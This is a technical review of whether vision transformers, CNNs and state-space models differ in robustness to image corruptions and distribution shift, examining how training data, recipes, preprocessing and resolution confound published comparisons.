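Two studies from 2021 did much to establish the claim. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared ViT with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Both kinds of network were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. ViT-L/16, a transformer with 305 million parameters, had an mCE of 45.5 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The larger BiT-R101x3, a ResNet-101 with three times the usual number of channels and 388 million parameters, did much worse, with an mCE of 58.3. Transformers also did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and Paul and Chen credited self-attention as well as pretraining.

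Their most striking claim is that ViT-L/16 was 4.3 times as accurate on ImageNet-A as BiT-R101x3, a network of similar size. But the results in their appendix imply accuracies of 28.1% for ViT-L/16 and 10.4% for BiT-R101x3, a factor of 2.7. The factor of 4.3 instead fits BiT-R101x1, which has an implied accuracy of 6.4% and only 45 million parameters, about one-seventh as many as ViT-L/16.

The lead was also much smaller without the extra training data. A small transformer, ViT-S/16, trained only on ImageNet-1k, scored 26.1% on ImageNet-R, compared with 25.3% for ResNet-50. An EfficientNetV2 with a simple attention block and 14 million parameters scored 32.7%. On ImageNet-A, it scored 7.4%, compared with 6.4% for ViT-S/16. Paul and Chen acknowledge that these networks were trained differently, especially in regularisation, and did not investigate how much that mattered.

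In the other study, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of training data. They tested three sizes of ViT, from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and five ResNets, from 23 million to 965 million. They compared versions trained on 1.3 million images (ImageNet-1k), 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) or 300 million (JFT-300M, a private Google collection).

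When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than ResNets of comparable size on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and making them larger did not help. With 12.8 million images, most transformers became more robust to corruptions. With 300 million, they beat the ResNets on most corruptions and gained more from additional size. They also needed 300 million images to begin beating the ResNets on ImageNet-A, although ResNet-50 was used to select that test set's images, which may put all ResNets at a disadvantage.

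Models that ranked higher on clean images generally also ranked higher under shift. Much of the transformers' advantage may therefore have come from higher clean accuracy, which they also reached only with a lot of data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that transformers are at least as robust as ResNets when pretrained on enough data, but later summaries often left out that condition.

### What extra training data does

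A larger benchmark shows how strongly the comparison depends on data. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures under similar conditions, then added ImageNet-21k pretraining to some of them. Their ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the corruption error, so higher is better.

| Network | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-C, with ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-A (%), ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-A (%), with ImageNet-21k |
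|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.9 | 50.2 | 3.8 | 23.1 |

ResNet-50 leads ViT-B/16 by 11.5 points on corruptions without the extra data and trails it by 7.5 points with it. Neither result isolates the effect of architecture, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters. Still, the reversal shows that which of the two models is more robust depends on the training data.

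Newer architectures benefit more equally from ImageNet-21k. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports results with and without this dataset for the CNN ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B, which have nearly the same number of parameters.

| Network | Pretraining | Clean (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
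| ConvNeXt-B | None | 83.7 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| Swin-B | None | 83.1 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 32.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 84.8 | 59.8 | 49.9 | 45.4 |

ConvNeXt-B leads in every column when both networks are trained on the same data. If a paper compared Swin-B with pretraining to ConvNeXt-B without it, Swin-B would lead by 8.1 points on ImageNet-R and 14.1 on ImageNet-A. Their clean accuracies would differ by only 1.1 points, so a reader who checked only clean accuracy would think the two networks were well matched.

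### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with aligned recipes

The best-known attempt at a fair comparison is *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that earlier studies compared networks of different sizes and trained them in different ways. They compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet-1k alone for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

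After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ReLU, the function that ResNet applies after its convolutions, with GELU, a smoother function that transformers use. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 40.3% as well. Under another attack, which pastes textured patches onto the image, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's augmentations, RandAugment and CutMix, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

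The same approach did not close the gap under distribution shift. The usual recipe for ResNet-50 uses the SGD optimiser, a learning rate that falls in steps, and no strong augmentation. DeiT's recipe uses the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate that falls smoothly, and three strong augmentations (RandAugment, mixup and CutMix). Bai and colleagues tried both recipes on ResNet-50, then searched for the best combination of their parts.

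| Network and recipe | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best combination | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, DeiT's recipe | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

They label the ImageNet-C column "mCE". ResNet-50's usual mCE is 76.7, however, so 57.9 must be the plain average error, without division by AlexNet's.

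The best combination is SGD, the smooth learning rate, RandAugment and mixup. DeiT-S still leads it by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture, not the recipe. But the recipe matters more than this suggests, since changing it removed more than half of DeiT-S's original lead on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and about a third on ImageNet-A.

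The effect of each augmentation also depended on the test set. Adding RandAugment and CutMix to ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.3% to 6.3% but lowered it on Stylized-ImageNet from 8.4% to 7.1%.

A hundred epochs is a short schedule for a transformer, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300. DeiT-S then led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but also by 1.8 points on clean images. They therefore compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and about the same clean accuracy.

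| Network, 300 epochs | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |

The transformer's lead is now 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. It shrinks most on ImageNet-A, as expected if ResNet-50 is at a particular disadvantage there. The leads on the other two datasets are better evidence that DeiT-S was more robust than ResNets.

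A further experiment used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. ResNet-50 did not become as robust as DeiT-S by imitating it, scoring 5.2% on ImageNet-A against its teacher's 12.2%. When the roles were reversed, DeiT-S scored 10.9%, still far above ResNet-50's 4.5%. Something in the architecture therefore probably affects robustness, but it may not be attention, because transformers differ from ResNets in many other ways.

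### Transformer designs in a CNN

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), two of the same researchers and their colleagues showed that a CNN can close the gap. They trained every network of DeiT-S's size with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and changed only the architecture. They first gave ResNet more modern building blocks, with convolutions that filter each channel separately, and kept computation close to DeiT-S's. This raised clean accuracy to about DeiT-S's level, but the networks remained clearly worse on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet.

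They then borrowed three features of transformers:

- The first layer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels that don't overlap. An ordinary ResNet starts with overlapping filters and reduces the image more gradually.
- The convolution filters grow from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, so that each output depends on a larger area, somewhat as in attention.
- Each block has one activation function and one normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through the network. A ResNet block has three of each.

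The table shows the results for one of their four building blocks, the one closest to ConvNeXt's.

| Network | Clean (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| Modernised CNN | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| with large patches only | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
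| with fewer layers only | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| with all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

The final CNN beats DeiT-S on all four shifted sets, although its clean accuracy is slightly lower. CNNs made from the other three building blocks also beat DeiT-S on all four sets, and training with three different seeds gave similar results. Self-attention therefore isn't necessary for this level of robustness.

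Large patches lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points but raised accuracy on every shifted set. Patches of four pixels made little difference. A first layer made of several small convolutions kept clean accuracy higher than large patches did, but helped less on most shifted sets. A designer who chose the first layer by clean accuracy would probably reject large patches, even though they are more robust.

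Removing layers worked only in certain positions. Keeping the wrong one of the three activation functions cut this CNN's clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%. Wang and colleagues chose the positions by trial and error, comparing results partly on the shifted test sets. DeiT-S had no such search, so part of the CNNs' advantage may come from the larger number of attempts. This possible advantage matters most on ImageNet-C, where the smallest lead over DeiT-S is 0.5 points. On ImageNet-R, all four CNNs lead by at least 4.0 points.

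The study did not test ImageNet-A, where Bai and colleagues had found the largest gap between DeiT-S and their best ResNet-50. It trained the larger versions of the redesigned CNNs with ConvNeXt's recipe, so their lead over the transformer DeiT-B comes from both the architecture and the recipe.

### One shared recipe or the best for each

Bai and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both aimed for aligned training, but Bai's group found transformers more robust under distribution shift, while Tang's group found CNNs more robust to corruptions and other natural changes. One reason for the disagreement is that they aligned training to different standards. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-S had the strong augmentation that transformers need. Tang and colleagues, in their larger benchmark, trained every network with only the light augmentation that is normal for CNNs (random crops, flips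 and colour changes). They still used AdamW for transformers, because training them with SGD can fail.

The light recipe suited ViT-B/16 poorly. Switching to a recipe designed for transformers raised its clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's 41.4 under the light recipe. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, on its own raised the ImageNet-C score to 40.5.

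A shared recipe would settle the matter if every recipe helped both families equally. Let $S_{T,r}$ and $S_{C,r}$ be the scores of a transformer and a CNN with training setup $r$. From setup 1 to setup 2, the transformer's lead changes by

$$(S_{T,2}-S_{C,2})-(S_{T,1}-S_{C,1})=(S_{T,2}-S_{T,1})-(S_{C,2}-S_{C,1}).$$

The right side is zero only if both networks gain the same amount. When Tang and colleagues added ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/16 gained 20.3 points on ImageNet-C and ResNet-50 gained 1.3, a shift of 19.0 points in ViT-B/16's favour. Both setups treat the two networks alike, but the one with pretraining favours ViT-B/16 and the one without it favours ResNet-50.

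A shared recipe is meant to rule out explanations other than architecture. Without one, an architecture could score higher only because its training augmentation resembles the test corruptions, for example. Pinto and colleagues argue in reply that using the same recipe for both families weakens at least one of them. They point out that DeiT performs much worse when trained for 100 epochs with fewer regularisation methods than with its full recipe. Results for a weakened network are of limited use to someone choosing the most robust network available, so they compare published networks as originally trained.

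They also object to matching networks by parameter count. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 each have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs roughly four times as much computation.

Under these conditions, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which also have nearly equal parameter counts, were close to a tie.

| Network | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
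| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.9 |

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention stops a network from relying on shortcuts. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles so that either half was enough to determine the label. After fine-tuning networks on these images, they shuffled one half at a time. Nearly every network stayed almost 100% accurate when the photographs were shuffled, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were. Both transformers and CNNs had learned the simple digits and ignored the vehicles. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, with 95.7% accuracy on shuffled photographs and 52.8% on shuffled digits.

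Transformers had no consistent advantage in their tests on backgrounds and textures either. Replacing an object's background with one from a different class, rather than another from the same class, lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 4.5 for Swin-B. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ViT-L/16 classified by shape most often, but Swin-B did so less often than ConvNeXt-B.

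When each architecture is trained with its own best recipe, nobody can tell whether the architecture or the recipe caused the result. Researchers developed ConvNeXt's architecture and training together, using many ideas from transformers. "Best" also depends on how long people have searched. For example, ResNet-50 was trained with an outdated recipe for years before researchers published the stronger A1 to A3 recipes. A tie between two published networks shows that both families can reach a certain level of robustness, but not that convolution and attention contribute equally to it.

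A better test of architecture would train each network with the same set of recipes, choose among the recipes using clean images only, and publish the results for every combination of network and recipe. Bai and colleagues came close to this for ResNet-50, but they chose its recipe by scores on the shifted sets and did not search for a better recipe for DeiT-S.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

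Researchers still disagree about how transformers compare with CNNs. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that early claims about transformers often rested on unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs. In the same month, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reported that transformers are generally more robust than CNNs. On its measure of how much a network relies on robust features, three networks it counts as transformers cluster above the CNNs. One of the three, MaxViT-T, combines attention with convolution, so the result is weak evidence against convolution. The work also acknowledges that advanced CNNs such as EfficientNet can be about as robust as transformers.

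Training data is easier to control than the full recipe. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects drawn only as scattered dots or short line segments, and compared CNNs with transformers using only networks trained on ImageNet-1k. CNNs averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.11$). As more fragments became visible, both families improved in almost the same way. The networks could still differ in augmentation and other parts of the recipe.

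Hesse and colleagues left out CNNs from before 2020 and took equal numbers of each architecture family from every kind of training, such as adversarial training. They compared networks only if their sizes differed by less than a million parameters. This avoids comparing a modern transformer with an old ResNet, but they acknowledge that it gives them less control than their other experiments, because two networks with the same kind of training can still have different training recipes.

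### Preprocessing at test time

A trained network's accuracy depends partly on how the test images are preprocessed. The standard procedure resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 by 224, and rescales the colour values. Pinto and colleagues used this procedure for all networks in their main results. They then repeated the tests with the settings recommended for each network in timm, the software library from which they took the weights.

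| Network | Clean (%), standard | Clean (%), recommended | ImageNet-A (%), standard | ImageNet-A (%), recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 | 80.05 | 10.97 | 26.89 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 | 84.19 | 27.11 | 53.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 | 77.85 | 24.17 | 23.31 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 84.33 | 47.08 | 46.36 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 | 85.53 | 52.63 | 52.63 |

The transformers and ConvNeXt hardly changed, but every BiT network improved greatly. BiT-R101x3 went from 20 points behind ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-A to almost 7 points ahead, with the same weights and the same photographs. (The text of the study gives BiT-R50x1's new score on ImageNet-A as 38.98%, but according to its table, this is the network's score on ImageNet-R.)

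BiT-R50x1 also overtook ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A. This result is poor evidence about transformers in general, because these ViT-B/16 weights are unusually weak. Their clean accuracy is about 78%, while Paul and Chen list 84% for the same architecture with the same pretraining data.

BiT's improvement is probably due to image size. BiT was fine-tuned on images larger than 224 pixels, so objects appear at a different scale under the standard procedure than they did in fine-tuning. However, with the recommended settings, BiT-R50x1 lost 0.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. ViT-L/16 also stayed ahead of BiT-R101x3 on ImageNet-R, by 61.8% to 50.1%.

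The same problem probably affected the early claim for transformers. Paul and Chen list a published clean accuracy of 84.7% for BiT-R101x3, but it scored only 79% in their test on 1,000 clean images. Sampling error for that many images is about ±2.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The score is close to the 78.2% that Pinto and colleagues measured with standard preprocessing. ViT-L/16 scored 83% in Paul and Chen's test, near its published 85.2%. Their comparison may therefore have put only the CNN at a disadvantage.

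Pinto and colleagues kept the standard procedure in their main results because tuning preprocessing for each network could overfit the test set. That concern is reasonable when searching for the best settings, but less so when using the settings published with the weights. A simple check is to compare a network's measured clean accuracy with its published value. A drop of five or six points, as with BiT, suggests that something is wrong even before testing on shifted images.

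### Resolution, interpolation and decoding

Some networks come in versions fine-tuned at a higher resolution. Pinto and colleagues compared 224 and 384 pixels for seven ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks. The higher resolution raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points on ImageNetV2 and by 8 to 17 points on ImageNet-A. ViT-L/16 gained the most on ImageNet-A, where its deficit to ConvNeXt-B shrank from 6.3 points to 0.2. ViT-B/16 gained 10.3 points on ImageNet-A but lost 2.5 on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. A table that mixes resolutions can therefore show a large lead on ImageNet-A that is due to resolution rather than to attention or convolution.

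Image libraries can produce slightly different pixels from the same file, even at a fixed resolution. They decode compressed images differently and offer several methods of interpolation, which calculates the pixels of a resized image from those of the original. Tang and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-S, which contains versions of the same images made with different decoders and with bilinear, nearest-neighbour or cubic interpolation. They measured the standard deviation of each network's accuracy across these versions.

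For ViT-B/16, the variation was 0.65 points with the light recipe and 0.41 with the recipe designed for transformers. These effects are much smaller than those of resolution, but they could easily make two laboratories' scores for the same network differ by half a point or more. The architectures whose scores varied least were all CNNs, and EfficientNet-B4 varied the least of these. Since the transformer recipe reduced the variation for ViT-B/16 by more than a third, this ranking too may partly reflect the light recipe that all the networks shared.

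### Cropping and zoom

Cropping affects accuracy most on test sets in which objects are small or have distracting surroundings. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged ImageNet-A images and cropped them to the centre, where the objects tend to be, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They also compared nine crop positions. Accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but only by one to five on their other test sets. A network can therefore improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by relying more on the centre of the image, without recognising unusual objects any better.

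Zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which seems to need some background to recognise an object. Combining the predictions from several enlarged crops raised accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but lowered it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the whole outline may be important.

The number of crops can change which architecture is more accurate. ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 have the same clean accuracy in this study. The table shows their accuracy on ObjectNet, again counting an image as correct if the model classifies any of its crops correctly.

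| Crops per image | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 36.2 | 30.9 |
| 36 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| 324 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

ResNet-50 leads by more than five points with the standard crop but trails by 2.5 points with 324 crops. A user could not expect the higher accuracies in practice, because nobody would know in advance which crop to trust, and even random guessing would reach 32% with 36 attempts. But they suggest that ResNet-50's lead with one crop comes more from how the standard crop frames the objects than from a greater ability to recognise them.

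## What matched comparisons of architectures find

When researchers hold size, clean accuracy or pretraining roughly constant, many of the large early differences between architectures shrink to a few points. This section covers matched comparisons of CNNs with transformers, and of transformers with state-space models. Each still leaves some factor unmatched, and in several cases that factor is enough to explain the result.

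### CNNs and transformers of equal size

In the largest such comparison, Hesse and colleagues matched 46 CNNs with 46 transformers to within a million parameters. Both groups average 40 million parameters and 81% clean accuracy.

The table shows this comparison and three others from the same study, in which pretraining changes and the architecture stays nearly the same. The last two columns give retention ratios on ImageNet-C and on the study's five out-of-domain sets.

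| Comparison | Networks per group | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → transformer | 46 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| CNNs: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Transformers: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, then fully fine-tuned | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

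The ratio of shifted to clean accuracy is higher for transformers than for CNNs, by 0.07 on corrupted images and 0.08 on other domains, and both differences are significant at $p<0.05$. Multiplying the ratios by the clean accuracy of 0.81 gives about 56% for transformers and 50% for CNNs on corrupted images, and 50% and 44% on the other domains. The choice of normalisation makes little difference because both groups have the same clean accuracy. The accuracy drop and the error ratio also favour transformers, and so would a comparison with a fitted line, which would predict the same shifted accuracy for both groups.

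Hesse and colleagues themselves urge caution about this result, but their one-line conclusion is bolder: transformers "consistently outperform CNNs across almost all quality dimensions."

The choice of networks matters much more than the normalisation. The CNNs are mostly RegNet, EfficientNet-v2 and ConvNeXt models. RegNet dates from 2020, so it was probably trained with a lighter recipe than most of the transformers were. The transformers include MaxViT, LeViT, CoaT and FastViT, which all combine attention with convolution, so the comparison isn't strictly between the two.

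The second and third rows of the table contain a different selection of CNNs and transformers. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, transformers lead by just 0.02 on corruptions and 0.01 on other domains. Among those trained with ImageNet-21k, the lead on other domains is 0.09, but it nearly disappears without the two EfficientNet-v2 outliers. The CNNs average 69 million parameters and the transformers 85 million, so the groups are not matched in size, but the results suggest that a different selection could have produced a tie.

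The more robust architecture is a convolutional network in some pairs and a transformer in others. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, leads the transformer Swin-B by about 5 points on the out-of-domain sets, with the same clean accuracy and almost the same size. The next table shows a newer pair, both with self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
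|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B (CNN) | 88 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EVA02-B/14 (transformer) | 87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Here the transformer's out-of-domain accuracy is about 4 points higher. If both networks kept the same share of their clean accuracy out of domain, the transformer's higher clean accuracy would explain only one of those points. However, the two networks learned from unlabelled images by different methods, so the architecture may not be the cause.

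### Pretraining compared with architecture

Pretraining can matter more than the choice between a CNN and a transformer. Self-supervised pretraining followed by full fine-tuning raises the out-of-domain ratio by 0.15, about twice the gap between the two families. This corresponds to a rise in accuracy from roughly 47% to 61%. For transformers, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raises the ratio by 0.08 and accuracy by about 9 points.

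On corruptions, the effects are closer in size. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raises the ratio by 0.04 for CNNs and 0.06 for transformers, compared with 0.07 for the choice of architecture. Self-supervised pretraining raises it by 0.06, but this result is not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that learning without labels causes the gain. Hesse and colleagues point out that self-supervised networks are usually pretrained on larger datasets, which may explain part of it. Whatever the cause, a well-pretrained CNN is likely to be a more robust choice than a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k.

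### Corruption scores close to zero

Hesse and colleagues compared 19 CNNs trained the standard way with versions of the same CNNs trained using the newer recipes A1, A2 and A3, which last 600, 300 and 100 epochs. One of their results is so extreme that it needs checking before anyone draws conclusions from it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
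| Standard | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

A ratio of 0.06 means an accuracy of about 5% on ImageNet-C, where AlexNet reaches 19%. Changes in brightness make up 5 of the 75 conditions in ImageNet-C. A network that kept 90% of its accuracy under these changes and got every other corrupted image wrong would have a ratio of

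$$\frac{5}{75}\times0.9=0.06 .$$

The A1 and A2 networks would therefore have to fail almost completely on every other type of corruption, including the mildest noise, fog and JPEG compression, which is hard to believe of networks with 80% clean accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes encourage overfitting to the training distribution. But A3, the shortest of the three recipes, has the lowest ratio. Strong augmentation doesn't usually cause such overfitting either. For example, in Bai and colleagues' experiments, DeiT's recipe slightly lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C.

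Several networks trained in other ways have the same problem, while close relatives do not.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | A1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50d | Standard | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| RegNet-y-800mf | Standard | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RegNet-y-4gf | Standard | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| RegNet-y-32gf | Standard | 0.81 | 0.60 |
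| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captioned pictures | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Captioned pictures | 0.62 | 0.04 |

It would be odd for a medium-sized RegNet to lose nearly all its accuracy on corrupted images when a smaller and a larger one kept more than half. The A1 to A3 recipes can't explain this, since none of the three RegNets in the table used them. The weights seem to have loaded correctly, because clean accuracy looks normal, but the evaluation may prepare corrupted images incorrectly for certain sets of weights. The numbers aren't enough to identify such a fault or rule out a real weakness. A quick check would be to retest a few of these networks on the mildest brightness images, where a sound network should lose very little accuracy.

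Until the cause is known, other results from the study also need care. Semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, appears to lower the average corruption ratio from 0.58 to 0.45, but two of the 13 semi-supervised networks account for half of that difference. ResNet-18 has a ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.47 for its standard version, and ResNet-50 has 0.07, compared with 0.51.

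The A1 to A3 networks may also distort the study's correlations. They make up 57 of the 326 models and combine near-zero corruption ratios with unusually high scores against two simple adversarial attacks. Among CNNs trained on ImageNet-1k, Hesse and colleagues found that networks more resistant to attacks were less robust to corruptions. They did not find this among CNNs trained on ImageNet-21k or among transformers, and neither of those groups contains A1 to A3 networks. The high attack scores are also doubtful, because the A1 networks average 0.47 on the simple attacks but only 0.05 on AutoAttack.

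RegNet-y-4gf also affects the comparison of CNNs and transformers, because it is in the CNN group. If its ratio were about 0.55, like those of related networks, the CNN average would rise by about 0.01. It would take about six such entries to produce the whole gap of 0.07 between the groups, so this network alone doesn't overturn the result.

### The first tests of state-space models

In 2024, Malik and colleagues ran one of the first broad robustness tests of state-space models. They compared VMamba and MambaVision, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, with ConvNeXt and two transformers, the standard ViT and Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image.

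The table shows how the smallest version of each network did in the occlusion test. ResNet-50's accuracy was 6.7% at the moderate level of occlusion and 0.4% at the severe level.

| Network | Undamaged (%) | Moderate (%) | Severe (%) | Share kept, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2 | 81.4 | 16.7 | 0.84 |
| ViT-T | 92.3 | 80.1 | 7.9 | 0.87 |
| VMamba-T | 97.4 | 90.5 | 34.8 | 0.93 |
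| MambaVision-T | 97.4 | 77.0 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Swin-T | 97.2 | 93.4 | 47.2 | 0.96 |

Before any patches are removed, ViT-T is five points less accurate than the others. The "T" for "tiny" is misleading, because a ViT-T usually has about 6 million parameters, while Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have about 29 million. Because ViT-T starts lower, its ranking against ConvNeXt-T depends on the measure. At the moderate level of patch removal, ConvNeXt-T is 1.3 points more accurate, but ViT-T keeps a larger share of its original accuracy. VMamba-T leads ViT-T on both measures, although about half of its 10.4-point lead in accuracy existed before any patches were removed.

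Malik and colleagues found that when patches are removed at random, Swin is more accurate than VMamba at all three model sizes and every level of damage. VMamba-T is slightly ahead only when the removed patches cover the main object and the damage is mild. In their summary, they nevertheless describe state-space models as the most robust overall to missing patches and say that Swin does better under extreme loss.

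Patch size also affects the ranking. Under mild damage, ConvNeXt-B and VMamba-B are within 0.3 points of each other with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but ConvNeXt-B leads by 6.4 points (90.8% to 84.4%) with patches of 8 by 8.

Malik and colleagues report that state-space models lose less accuracy on average than Swin and ConvNeXt under common corruptions such as noise and blur. VMamba also led narrowly in later tests by Dünkel and colleagues. These results show that state-space models can compete with the best CNNs and transformers. But the tests used each network's published weights, so differences in training could explain small leads.

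### The same self-supervised pretraining

*RNN as Linear Transformer*, from November 2025, controls training much more closely. It pretrained three networks on ImageNet with DINO, a self-supervised method, and then trained a final layer on the labels. The networks use ordinary attention, Mamba and linear attention, and each has 85 to 88 million parameters. It made only small changes to the training settings, such as a looser limit on the size of each update.

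| Test set (accuracy in %) | Attention (ViT-B) | Mamba | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | 66.6 | 66.6 | 62.5 |
| ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| ImageNetV2, TopImages | 80.7 | 80.2 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.5 | 27.6 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.4 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.0 | 33.1 | 32.7 |

The study also lists accuracy with the ReaL labels as a robustness result, although that test involves no distribution shift.

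ViT-B and Mamba are almost equally accurate on clean images, so their accuracies on shifted datasets are directly comparable. ViT-B leads by 4.9 points on ImageNet-R and 1.2 on ImageNet-A, while Mamba leads by 2.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. They tie on MatchedFrequency, the hardest version of ImageNetV2. ViT-B leads by an average of 1.0 points across these four datasets, but Mamba would be slightly ahead without ImageNet-R.

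The study attributes the overall order to the rank of each mixing operation, but the ImageNetV2 results do little to support this explanation. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older CNNs uses only clean accuracy, and it predicts 66.6% for ViT-B, 66.5% for Mamba and 62.7% for linear attention. The measured values are within 0.2 points of these, at 66.6%, 66.6% and 62.5%. The results therefore give no sign that any of these mixing operations makes a network more robust on this test.

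On ImageNet-R, linear attention keeps 44% of its clean accuracy, compared with 42% for Mamba and 49% for ViT-B. The three networks follow the predicted order in accuracy on this set, but not in the share of clean accuracy they keep.

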